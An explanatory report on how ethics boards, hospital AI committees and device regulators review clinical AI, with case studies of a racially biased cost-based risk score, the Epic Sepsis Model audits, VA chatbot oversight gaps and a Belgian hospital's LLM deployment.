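# Ethics review boards, consent and central oversight of clinical AI: what they can and cannot catch

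## The tools, the reviewers and the harms at issue

Clinical AI is software that learns from data and that doctors, nurses or patients use in care. Several bodies may examine such a tool before it enters routine use. An ethics board reviews research on people, a hospital AI committee decides which tools the hospital's staff may use, and a device regulator decides which products a company may sell. Researchers and doctors may also have to ask patients for consent. Ethics review and consent are older than the software and were designed with injections, drugs and surgery in mind. How well they work for algorithms is still an open question.

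### Four kinds of clinical AI

A risk score uses the data in a patient's record to estimate how likely an event is. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common target. The software takes in vital signs and laboratory results as they arrive and alerts a nurse when the estimate crosses a threshold. An earlier warning does not always help the patient. *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) report on the ethics review of AI studies, mentions a randomised trial in which the tool predicted sepsis three hours earlier than in the comparison group, but mortality and the length of hospital stays did not change.

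An image reader labels pictures such as X-rays, skin photographs or microscope slides. In one WHO example, a university team planned to train software to recognise bacteria and fungi, using 25,000 microscope images the university had collected over the years for teaching.

Note-writing tools record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft an entry for the medical record, which the doctor corrects and signs. They use large language models, software that produces text from patterns in very large collections of writing. Most medical chatbots also use these models to answer typed questions, for example when a patient asks whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department. An agent can take actions, such as booking an appointment or preparing a prescription for a doctor to approve.

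### Ethics boards and why they exist

An ethics board is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. Its legal name in the United States is institutional review board (IRB), and many other countries call it a research ethics committee (REC). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, explains in *Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) and Protection of Human Subjects in Clinical Trials* that the board's purpose is to protect participants' rights and welfare, both in advance and by periodic review.

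The *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), requires a board to have at least five members. One must work mainly in science, one mainly outside it, and at least one must have no tie to the institution. Members may not review a project in which they have a conflicting interest, except to supply information. The board may invite outside specialists when its members lack the necessary knowledge, which matters for AI, but the specialists cannot vote. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse. The federal regulation *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research* also lets it withdraw approval if researchers depart from its requirements.

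These powers grew out of a series of abuses. The war crimes trials at Nuremberg produced the Nuremberg Code, a set of standards for judging the doctors and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In 1964 the World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of principles. According to the association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, the declaration was meant to protect all people from unethical medical experiments. The association last revised it in 2024.

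Codes alone did not stop the abuses. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recount that in 1963 researchers injected live cancer cells into poor elderly patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in New York without their consent. Reports like this one led the US Public Health Service to require in 1966 that every institution receiving its research grants set up a review committee. The same year, the physician Henry Beecher published 22 examples of unethical or doubtful studies from mainstream medical journals. The National Academies report *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) describes one of them, in which researchers injected hepatitis virus into children seeking admission to the Willowbrook State School.

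The Public Health Service was meanwhile running one of the worst such studies itself. In 1932 it began following 600 Black men in Alabama, 399 of them with syphilis, to record how the disease progresses untreated. Researchers did not obtain the men's informed consent and told them they were being treated for "bad blood", according to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. They kept withholding effective treatment long after it became generally available. Newspapers exposed the study in 1972, and two years later Congress created a national commission to identify principles for research on people.

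*The Belmont Report*, which the commission published in 1979, named three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part and protecting those who cannot decide. Beneficence is the duty to avoid harm, maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. The commission derived three practical requirements from these principles: informed consent, an assessment of risks and benefits, and fair selection of participants.

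In 1981, HHS and the FDA revised their regulations based on the Belmont Report. According to HHS, 15 US federal departments and agencies adopted a shared set of rules, the Common Rule, in 1991. The current version, in effect since 2018, covers research that those agencies conduct or support. The FDA has separate rules for trials of the drugs and devices it regulates, including trials that companies fund entirely themselves.

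In each of these cases a researcher did something to a particular person, and the people ethics boards protect are still research participants. A patient whose doctor uses an AI tool in ordinary care is usually not a research participant, so no ethics board is responsible for that patient. The same is true of people on whom a hospital uses a tool years after the study that produced it. This focus on individual participants suits AI poorly. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research participants, argued in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) that the most important harms of AI research fall on groups, not individuals.

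There is also little direct evidence of how well the boards do their job. The United States has about 2,300 of them, and federal agencies inspect few. One agency aims for only three or four routine inspections a year, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

### Hospital AI committees and device regulators

A hospital AI committee decides which AI tools staff in a hospital or health system may use in care, whether or not that use counts as research. The Common Rule fixes the membership and powers of an ethics board, whereas a hospital AI committee generally gets its powers from the hospital's management, which can make them broad or narrow. An ethics board judges whether a study treats its participants acceptably, while a hospital AI committee has to ask who will answer the tool's alerts, who will notice if it stops working,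 and whether it is good enough for the patients on the hospital's own wards.

The Belmont Report held that a doctor who tries something new is not, for that reason alone, doing research. But it made ["medical practice committees"](#), which resemble hospital AI committees, responsible for insisting that a major innovation become part of a formal research project early on. On that view, part of a hospital AI committee's job is to sometimes send a tool to the ethics board.

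A device regulator, such as the FDA, decides whether a company may sell a tool as a medical product for a stated use. It judges the product for a whole country and leaves each hospital to decide whether the tool suits its own patients.

### How to measure whether a tool is accurate

All these reviewers will eventually see a tool described as "90% accurate" or something similar, which can mean several things. In an invented example, a hospital runs a sepsis score on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis.

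| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. A nurse who answers every alert will therefore find no sepsis about seven times out of ten.

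Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose another hospital uses the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on 1,000 patients of whom only 10 develop sepsis. The tool gives 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so the positive predictive value drops to about 7%.

The area under the curve summarizes in one number how well a score separates patients who have a condition from those who don't. To calculate it, an analyst moves the alert threshold from its highest setting to its lowest, plots sensitivity against the share of patients without the condition who trigger false alarms, and measures the area beneath the curve. The result is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Because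 the number covers every threshold, it does not show how many false alarms nurses will face at the one threshold their hospital uses, so the two hospitals above could have the same area under the curve.

These measures need a right answer to compare the output with. Whether a patient developed sepsis has a yes-or-no answer, but a drafted note or a chatbot's advice can be partly right, or accurate but misleading. Results for language models are also less stable, as WHO points out that the output can depend heavily on how the user words the question. WHO adds that a model may do well on a medical test because the test questions were in its training data.

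### Types of algorithmic harm

Algorithmic harm is injury, worse care or unfair treatment that an AI tool's output, or people's use of it, contributes to. The simplest type is an error about one patient. For example, the sepsis score in the table missed 10 people. A language model can also hallucinate, which means stating something false in fluent prose, such as an allergy the patient never mentioned or a reference that does not exist.

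An acceptable average can hide much worse performance for a subgroup. Suppose 40 of the 50 sepsis patients speak the hospital's main language, and the tool catches 36 of them but only 4 of the other 10. Overall sensitivity is 80%, but it is 40% for the smaller group. One cause is data that come mostly from one sex or ethnic group. Another, which WHO mentions, is that some algorithms handle certain voices or skin pigments poorly. Nobody will see the gap unless someone measures subgroup performance, meaning accuracy for each group separately.

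Sometimes developers train a tool to predict the wrong thing. A hospital may want to find its sickest patients, but its database has no direct measure of how sick each patient is, so the developers use the cost of past care as a substitute. People who are ill but have had little care then look healthy. This harm is hard to spot from accuracy figures, since the tool may predict cost extremely well.

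Other harms come from how staff respond to the tools. When most alerts are false, nurses learn to dismiss them and leave even the correct ones unanswered, a problem called alert overload. Automation bias is the opposite habit, accepting a machine's output when one's own judgement should have corrected it. WHO expects language models to make automation bias worse, and considers patients especially vulnerable because they lack the training to recognise a false answer.

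A tool can also get worse after approval if the hospital begins to admit different patients, the laboratory changes its equipment, doctors change how they treat or record a disease, or the vendor updates the software. Any resulting change in performance is called drift, and tests done beforehand cannot measure it.

Loss of privacy, unlike the other harms, can result from a perfectly accurate tool. In November 2026 ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) reported that a US healthcare organisation had cut off access to an AI tool for clinical decisions after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. Removing names from data helps less than it once did because, as SACHRP notes, someone who combines several datasets may be able to identify the people in them.

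### A test for every reviewer

Even a careful reviewer, whether an ethics board, a hospital AI committee or a regulator, can catch a harm only if the tool is submitted for review, evidence of the harm arrives in time, and the reviewer has the power to change or stop the tool. A reviewer can still decide badly when all three conditions are met.

The organisation that blocked the AI tool had the power to do so, but by the time it found out, information from the patient records was already in the platform. The lack of timely evidence is a bigger problem for drift, because on the day of approval there is no evidence of it yet.

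Ethics boards can fail on each condition. SACHRP concluded that only a subset of AI studies needs review under the Common Rule, and WHO adds that private companies may never submit their research to a board. Evidence often comes too late, because boards examine a study before it begins, while problems such as bias may surface only near its end. Boards are supposed to review a study again while it is running, but WHO finds that they often neglect this because they lack resources. A board can halt a study, but it normally has no power over a finished product that a hospital buys for routine care.

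## How known failures of clinical algorithms were found

Academic researchers found serious faults in two widely used risk scores, but only after hospitals had relied on them for years. In a third case, from 2025 and 2026, government inspectors warned about chatbots in veterans' hospitals before anyone had documented an injury. All of these tools were used in routine care, which ethics boards usually do not review.

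### A score that mistook low spending for good health

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose which patients to offer them to. One widely used tool calculated a risk score from a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs. One large academic hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. For patients with lower scores that were still above the 55th percentile, it asked their own doctors to consider enrolling them.

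The tool did not use race. Its maker had trained it to predict how much a patient would cost in the following year, assuming that expensive patients need the most care.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), tested that assumption on the hospital's records for 49,618 primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 were Black and 43,539 White. They compared each patient's score with the patient's costs and health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, so anyone who checked how well the tool predicted cost, its target, would have seen little sign of bias. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used tools in 2016, including this one, and had judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

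The fault appeared only in the health data. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. The fault arose because hospitals and insurers spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

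In the audit's best-known result, a simulation estimated that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers took the White patient just above the cut-off and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally healthy. No real tool produced the 46.5%, because the simulation used the patients' actual health, which a tool has to predict.

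The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. This comparison is the better guide to what a developer could have achieved by choosing a different target, and the share still almost doubled. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat less accurate at predicting cost. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

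Doctors did little to correct the error, even though they had a say in who joined the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

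Obermeyer and colleagues do not say who at the hospital approved the tool, or when. The only ethics board they mention reviewed their own audit. The scores date from 2013 to 2015 and the article from October 2019, so the fault went unpublished for roughly four to six years or more. The researchers could find it because they had the tool's inputs, scores and training target, as well as the patients' medical records. Outsiders rarely get all of these for a commercial product.

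The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new prediction target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A later article, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, cautions that the finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre. The company's national replication weakens that caution, although other developers' tools could still behave differently. The article also suggests that ethics and compliance teams may not have known enough about fairness measures to audit the tool. This is plausible but speculative, because the audit contains nothing about what such teams knew or whether anyone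 asked them.

### A sepsis alert that missed two-thirds of cases

Epic Systems makes the electronic health record software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score that the software recalculates for each patient every 15 minutes. Epic had developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

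The University of Michigan's audit of Epic's sepsis prediction model began after the health system asked the audit's eventual senior author to chair a committee on machine learning, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Nobody independent of Epic had validated the model. The case is therefore partly a success for a hospital AI committee, although the audit came after the health system had licensed the model.

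The Michigan team compared Epic's sepsis prediction scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them (about 7%). The area under the curve was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports that at an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%.

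For 1,000 admissions with 70 cases of sepsis, those rates give roughly the following counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Staff would have to check 181 patients to find 23 with sepsis, and another 47 would have sepsis without an alert. (The positive predictive value in the table is nearly 13%, slightly above the audit's 12%, because the true share of sepsis cases was a little under 7%.)

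The model helped fewer patients than the 23 it caught, because doctors had already started treating most of them. In the full data, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. That is about 5 in every 1,000 admissions, or one for every 38 patients who triggered an alert.

*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by the University of Michigan's health policy institute, IHPI, attributes Epic's much higher accuracy figure to its definition of sepsis. Epic had set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, but the patients who most need an alert are those whose sepsis clinicians have not recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores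 from after a clinician had intervened.

Epic disputed the audit when it came out in June 2021. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said in a statement that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. It said a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It also said staff might have missed the 183 patients without the model.

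Epic's point about the threshold is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced the 158 false alarms, but it would also have missed at least as many sepsis cases, a trade-off that Epic acknowledged in the same statement. Raising the threshold could not have improved the area under the curve, which covers every threshold. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger, since earlier treatment can save lives. But the researchers used old records, so they could not tell whether an alert would have changed anyone's treatment.

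Later tests of the original model gave mixed results. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults at the same health system. When researchers counted only predictions made before patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, the model did no better than chance. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas. Within a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and the median alert gave staff no advance warning.

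Andrew Wong, the first author of the 2021 audit, later led a study of four US health systems in which the original model's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The 2021 result was near the bottom of that range, and at the best site the model performed about as well as Epic had said it would, so one hospital's audit could not have shown whether the tool was good enough for the others.

Epic released a revised model with a new definition of sepsis in August 2022. The company said it had begun work in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). If so, work began four months before the audit was published, so the publication cannot have prompted the revision.

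The revised model is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at the same four health systems, after each system had adjusted the model to its own patients. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

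These figures also depend on whether researchers evaluate a model once per hospital stay, using the patient's highest score, or evaluate every prediction separately, which is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, published in June 2026, the revised model's area under the curve was 0.86 by stay and 0.62 by prediction. There were about 24 false alerts for each true one.

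Many hospitals kept using the original model after its fault was published. According to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. All four health systems in the study had used the original to trigger alerts until they switched. The University of Michigan switched around November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published the audit. Wong and colleagues do not explain the delay, but they say the hospitals depended on the models for clinical care.

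### Chatbots in veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health service for veterans. It gives staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A doctor can paste in clinical information with an instruction, called a prompt, and copy the output into the patient's medical record.

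The department's inspector general, an independent watchdog, opened a review of these tools in October 2025. Its early warning three months later, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks. FEDagent's report on the warning, *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*, described VA GPT as newly launched. The inspectors therefore raised the alarm much sooner than the researchers in the other two cases.

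The inspectors found the problem without testing the tools. They interviewed officials and read policies, minutes and internal messages to find out who was responsible for safety. The acting director of a three-person AI institute and the department's chief AI officer were running the work through an informal collaboration. They had not coordinated with the health service's patient safety centre before giving staff the tools. The centre's AI lead described attempts to make contact and only one meeting about AI with the office that housed the institute.

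The VA Office of Inspector General's full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), explains why the usual safeguards did not apply to the chat tools. US government policy requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, keep monitoring it and provide human oversight. This category includes tools whose output is a main basis for decisions about people's health. VA classed Ambient AI Scribe, a note-writing tool it was piloting, as high-impact but left out the chat tools, which its AI leaders compared to search engines.

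The inspectors considered the comparison flawed, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chat tool writes new text. They also had evidence of how staff used the chat tools, from an application two employees had built for sharing prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising information. Staff were therefore using the chat tools for much the same job as the scribe, but without its safeguards.

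This is persuasive evidence of a gap in oversight, but it does not show how often the tools were wrong, so the inspectors relied on an outside study of AI-written clinical notes. In that study, 1.5% of sentences were hallucinated, and 44% of the hallucinations were major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is about 7 major hallucinations per 1,000 sentences. The rate at VA could be higher or lower, since it depends on the model and the prompt, and VA did not check which prompts its staff used. The inspectors were more careful when they used Copilot Chat to help analyse their own evidence. They used prompts that colleagues had reviewed and compared the output with the original documents.

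The VA Office of Inspector General documented no patient injuries. Its staff searched the system in which VA employees report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This does not prove safety, because the reporting form had no category for AI and VA could not tell which medical records a chat tool had helped to write. If a chat tool left a blood thinner out of a summary and the patient later bled during surgery, staff might report a medication error and never learn that software had written the summary.

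VA's leaders put rapid access first and regarded some safeguards as impractical. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", and a 2025 White House memorandum had told agencies to remove needless bureaucracy around AI. But the memorandum also required safeguards in proportion to the risk, and the inspectors argued that VA had neglected that requirement.

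After the first warning, the AI leaders gave the patient safety centre a place on an AI committee, and the centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. VA accepted the final report's recommendations, one only in principle, and aimed to finish the work by April 2027, fifteen months after the first warning. The tools have already changed. Neither could search the web during the review, but VA has since reported that Copilot Chat can.

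### Why these cases cannot give a detection rate

These cases are not a random sample, so they don't show that internal review rarely works. Researchers who find a harmful tool in use can publish a paper about it, whereas a committee that turns down a harmful tool usually just tells the vendor. Public records of tools that committees stopped are scarce.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose hospital AI committees review 100 tools, 20 of which would harm patients. In the first case, the committees quietly reject 15 of the 20, and researchers later expose two of the five that go into use. In the second, the committees reject only one, and researchers expose two of the 19 that go into use. The committees caught 75% of the harmful tools in the first case and 5% in the second, but readers of medical journals would see two failures in both.

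Calculating a detection rate would require knowing the total number of harmful tools, including those the committees stopped and those nobody noticed. Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates that tools of the type they audited scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. Their audit of one such tool cannot show how many of the others had a similar fault.

Published failures are also skewed towards tools that are easy to study. A risk score leaves a number in the patient's record, which researchers can later compare with what happened to the patient. Both audits of risk scores used records from academic health systems, which employ people with the skills and time to make that comparison. A chatbot's sentence looks like any other once a doctor has pasted it into a note, so errors in such notes are much less likely to become the subject of a published audit, even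 if they are harming patients.

Patient complaints do not reliably reveal failures, because patients can complain about an AI tool only if they know their doctor used one. When the news site Task & Purpose asked Vietnam Veterans of America about the chat tools, a director of the group said its members had reported no problems.

Publishing every committee's decisions would help but would not give an exact rate. When a committee rejects a tool, no patient is exposed to it, so there is usually no way to confirm that it would have done harm. A hospital's only option would be to run the tool on live data with its output hidden from staff, which would show how often the tool was wrong but not how doctors and nurses would have responded to it.

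## Deciding whether a project needs ethics board review

In the United States, an AI project needs an ethics board's approval if either the Common Rule or the FDA's rules for testing medical devices require it. Neither covers a hospital that simply starts using a product in ordinary care.

### What the Common Rule covers

Under the Common Rule, a board has to review a project only if it is research, involves a human subject and is not exempt.

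Section 46.102(l) of the HHS regulation defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge that applies beyond the people or place studied. Testing and evaluation can count as research. Risk is not part of the definition, so a dangerous change to routine care may not count as research, even though a harmless survey might.

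SACHRP, a committee whose advice is not binding, considers training or validating an algorithm to be research unless nobody will use the algorithm on any other data. It rejects some people's broader argument that this work is not research because it only shows how the algorithm performs on one dataset. The committee sees a team that wants to use its tool on future patients as doing the same thing as a company developing a laboratory test, and thinks both should face the same oversight. Nearly all clinical AI is meant for future patients, so on this reading most of its development is research.

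Section 46.102(e) defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through interaction or intervention, or uses private information that makes it easy to tell who the person is, such as a medical record. Intervention includes changing the person's surroundings for the sake of the study. Research on scans without names or record numbers therefore usually involves no human subjects in the legal sense. Research on the records of people who have died doesn't either.

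A scan that is not identifiable when a hospital releases it can become identifiable later. WHO describes a researcher in New Zealand who removed the identifying details from a set of chest X-rays and shared them with researchers worldwide. A later project showed that chest X-rays of the same person could be linked, so anyone who also held named X-rays of these patients could have identified them. The platforms hosting the images were then asked to take them down. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine what "identifiable" means at least every four years, and in 2022 SACHRP said this was overdue.

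Section 46.104 exempts several categories of research on human subjects. The most important one for AI is secondary research, which uses information that someone collected for another purpose, such as treating a patient. It is exempt in any of four situations:

- The information is publicly available.
- The researcher records it without identifying details, does not contact the people concerned and does not try to identify them.
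- The researcher only collects and analyses health information whose use is regulated by HIPAA, the US health privacy law.
- A federal agency uses information the government already holds, under certain privacy safeguards.

The HIPAA exemption is the broadest for hospitals because it covers records that still carry patients' names. SACHRP, in separate recommendations on this exemption, explains that it removes the need for both board review and the patient's informed consent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule*, HIPAA, the privacy law, still requires the patient's authorisation for research unless an ethics board or a similar privacy board waives it. A board may therefore still see an exempt project, but only to decide a question of privacy.

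Congress and federal agencies did not write these exemptions with AI in mind. SACHRP concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses.

### When the FDA's rules apply

Software is a medical device if it is meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, according to Mayo Clinic training slides titled *A Streamlined & Compliant IRB Review of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects* (Eto, 2024). Congress has excluded some decision-support software from this definition, broadly tools that let a doctor check the basis of each recommendation. Only the Common Rule is relevant to those tools.

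A study of whether a device is safe or effective is a clinical investigation, so three parts of the federal regulations apply: 21 CFR 50 on consent, 21 CFR 56 on ethics boards and 21 CFR 812 on devices under investigation. The FDA's definition of a device investigation does not mention generalizable knowledge, so even a test meant to inform a single hospital can count as one.

The FDA also defines human subjects more broadly than the Common Rule does. According to Eto, people can be subjects under the FDA's definition even if the researcher has only de-identified data about them. In Eto's example, a researcher validates a colleague's cancer model on de-identified images. The Common Rule would not require review, but on Eto's reading the FDA's rules may.

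Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady read the rules differently. In *Institutional Review Board Approval*, a guide for people who run trials in ordinary care, they write that AI trials using de-identified data are exempt from board review. A developer who hopes to sell the tool has the most reason to follow Eto. Duke University (2024) tells its researchers that a study collecting data for a marketing application must follow the FDA's rules on consent and board review, even if it is exempt from the rules on investigational devices.

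The word "exempt" is confusing here because an exempt project under the Common Rule usually needs no board approval, while an exempt device study still does. The exemption only means that the board does not have to judge how risky the device is. Eto lists four conditions for a diagnostic tool to qualify: it is non-invasive, it requires no invasive procedure, it puts no energy into the body, and an established test will confirm its output. An AI tool can easily fail the last condition, particularly if it is meant to detect a disease earlier than existing tests can. Eto's example is a model that predicts pregnancy one week after conception, when no urine test could confirm the result.

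### The board's decision on risk

If a device study is not exempt, the sponsor (the company or researcher responsible for the study) first judges whether it poses a significant risk and explains its reasoning to the board. The board can disagree, and can ask the FDA for help. One question in a flowchart from Oregon State University (2016) is whether the device presents a potential for serious risk to the participant's health, safety or welfare.

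Whether a project needs ethics board review depends on how the study will use the device. Stanford University tells sponsors to judge the proposed use, not the device alone. For example, a sepsis score hidden from nurses and doctors is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the same software could contribute to a death if doctors withhold antibiotics from patients with low scores.

A significant-risk study cannot start until the FDA has approved an application for an investigational device exemption. For any other non-exempt device study, the ethics board's approval is enough. The sponsor still has to follow shorter rules on matters such as consent, monitoring and record-keeping, but nobody has to tell the FDA. The College of St. Scholastica's *SOP #40 Research Studies Involving Investigational Medical Devices* notes that a researcher may therefore conduct such a study without the FDA knowing.

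The board's decision therefore determines whether the FDA examines the study before it begins. If a board with little knowledge of AI wrongly accepts a sponsor's claim that the risk is not significant, the FDA may have no chance to correct the mistake. Stanford also warns against confusing "non-significant risk" with "minimal risk", the Common Rule's category for harm no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations. A device study can fall below the FDA's threshold for significant risk and still expose patients to more than minimal risk.

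### Four projects

The table shows how the two sets of rules would usually treat four projects. The FDA column assumes that the tool is a medical device.

| Project | Common Rule | FDA device rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on de-identified scans | No human subject, or exempt | May apply, especially once the team tests a finished model |
| Silent evaluation of a new tool | Often exempt or not research | Board approval |
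| Randomised trial of alerts | Board approval | Board approval, usually with a decision on risk |
| Hospital switches on a vendor's model | Not research | No study for a board to review |

In the first project, the research team has no human subjects under the Common Rule if the hospital removes the identifying details before handing over the scans. If the team removes them itself, the project does involve human subjects but can be exempt. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* says that such work generally qualifies for exemption or for expedited review, in which one or a few board members review the project instead of the full board.

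A silent evaluation runs a tool on live patient data but hides the output from care staff. If the hospital only wants to know whether the tool suits its own patients, it can argue it is not doing research. If it also wants to produce general findings, the HIPAA exemption may apply, since the researchers only collect and analyse information. Under the FDA's rules, however, Eto would send an evaluation of an untested device to a board and require the hospital to keep the output out of medical records. Once the hospital puts the output into patients' records, the study no longer qualifies as an exempt device study, and someone has to decide whether the risk is significant.

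In the randomised trial, the software shows nurses alerts for half the patients, chosen at random, and researchers compare the results. The researchers are changing patients' care to learn from it, so the patients are human subjects and the exemption for secondary research cannot apply. Nurses may be human subjects too, if the researchers record how each nurse responds. The board has to review the trial, although it may let the researchers proceed without asking each patient for consent.

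The hospital that switches on a vendor's model may expose more patients to it than the trial does, but it is not trying to produce general knowledge. The two risk scores described earlier came into routine use this way. Perversely, a hospital needs a board's permission to show alerts for half of its patients and measure the effect, but it can show them for every patient without permission or any measurement.

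Other countries treat the same projects differently. According to WHO, research on anonymised health data in the United Kingdom does not need ethics approval if an agreement covers the data's use. The American result for the scans is similar, although the HIPAA exemption also covers named records. The Indian Council of Medical Research is stricter and requires ethics review when researchers use health datasets or reuse medical records, so an Indian team would have to take the scan project to a board.

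### Research or quality improvement?

Quality improvement aims to improve care at one institution, not to produce general knowledge, and it usually needs no ethics board approval. *Modernizing the Institutional Review Board Process for Implementation Science* contrasts it with research on people, which often tests unproven treatments. Quality improvement usually refines a process in line with established standards and adds little risk to routine care.

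An untested AI tool is hard to classify under this distinction, because its purpose may be to improve local care while its risks resemble those of an experimental treatment. Eto lists quality improvement with untested products as a gap in regulation, and argues that measuring the outcomes of AI software is not quality improvement. Many boards may disagree, as the line is unclear even without AI. *Quality improvement in palliative care* notes that many quality improvement projects create new knowledge, and *Quality Improvement in Canadian Nephrology* found that Canadian ethics boards differ in how they handle them.

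Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, built a large language model into its electronic health records to answer doctors' questions about a patient using the patient's notes and the medical literature. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, report that the ethics committee classed the project as a "practice study". This classification allowed the hospital to use the model in live care without a formal clinical trial protocol.

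In a one-month pilot, 28 senior doctors from nine specialties had 482 conversations with the model. Eighteen of them used it daily, and five gave up after trying it. The hospital then made it available throughout the institution, where 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations in five months.

The hospital's medical leadership authorised the project, the data protection officer advised on privacy, and the hospital notified the Belgian medicines agency that it was using a medical device it had made itself. Griot and colleagues describe the tool as optional and "non-interventional", and say that it did not alter clinical decision-making.

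Their own data make that description doubtful. In 121 of the 482 pilot conversations, about a quarter, the doctor began by asking about possible diagnoses. One doctor asked what could explain a patient's falling oxygen level, and the model's answer led the team to consider tuberculosis, which they had not thought of. The answer influenced a clinical decision, though it may have been good for the patient.

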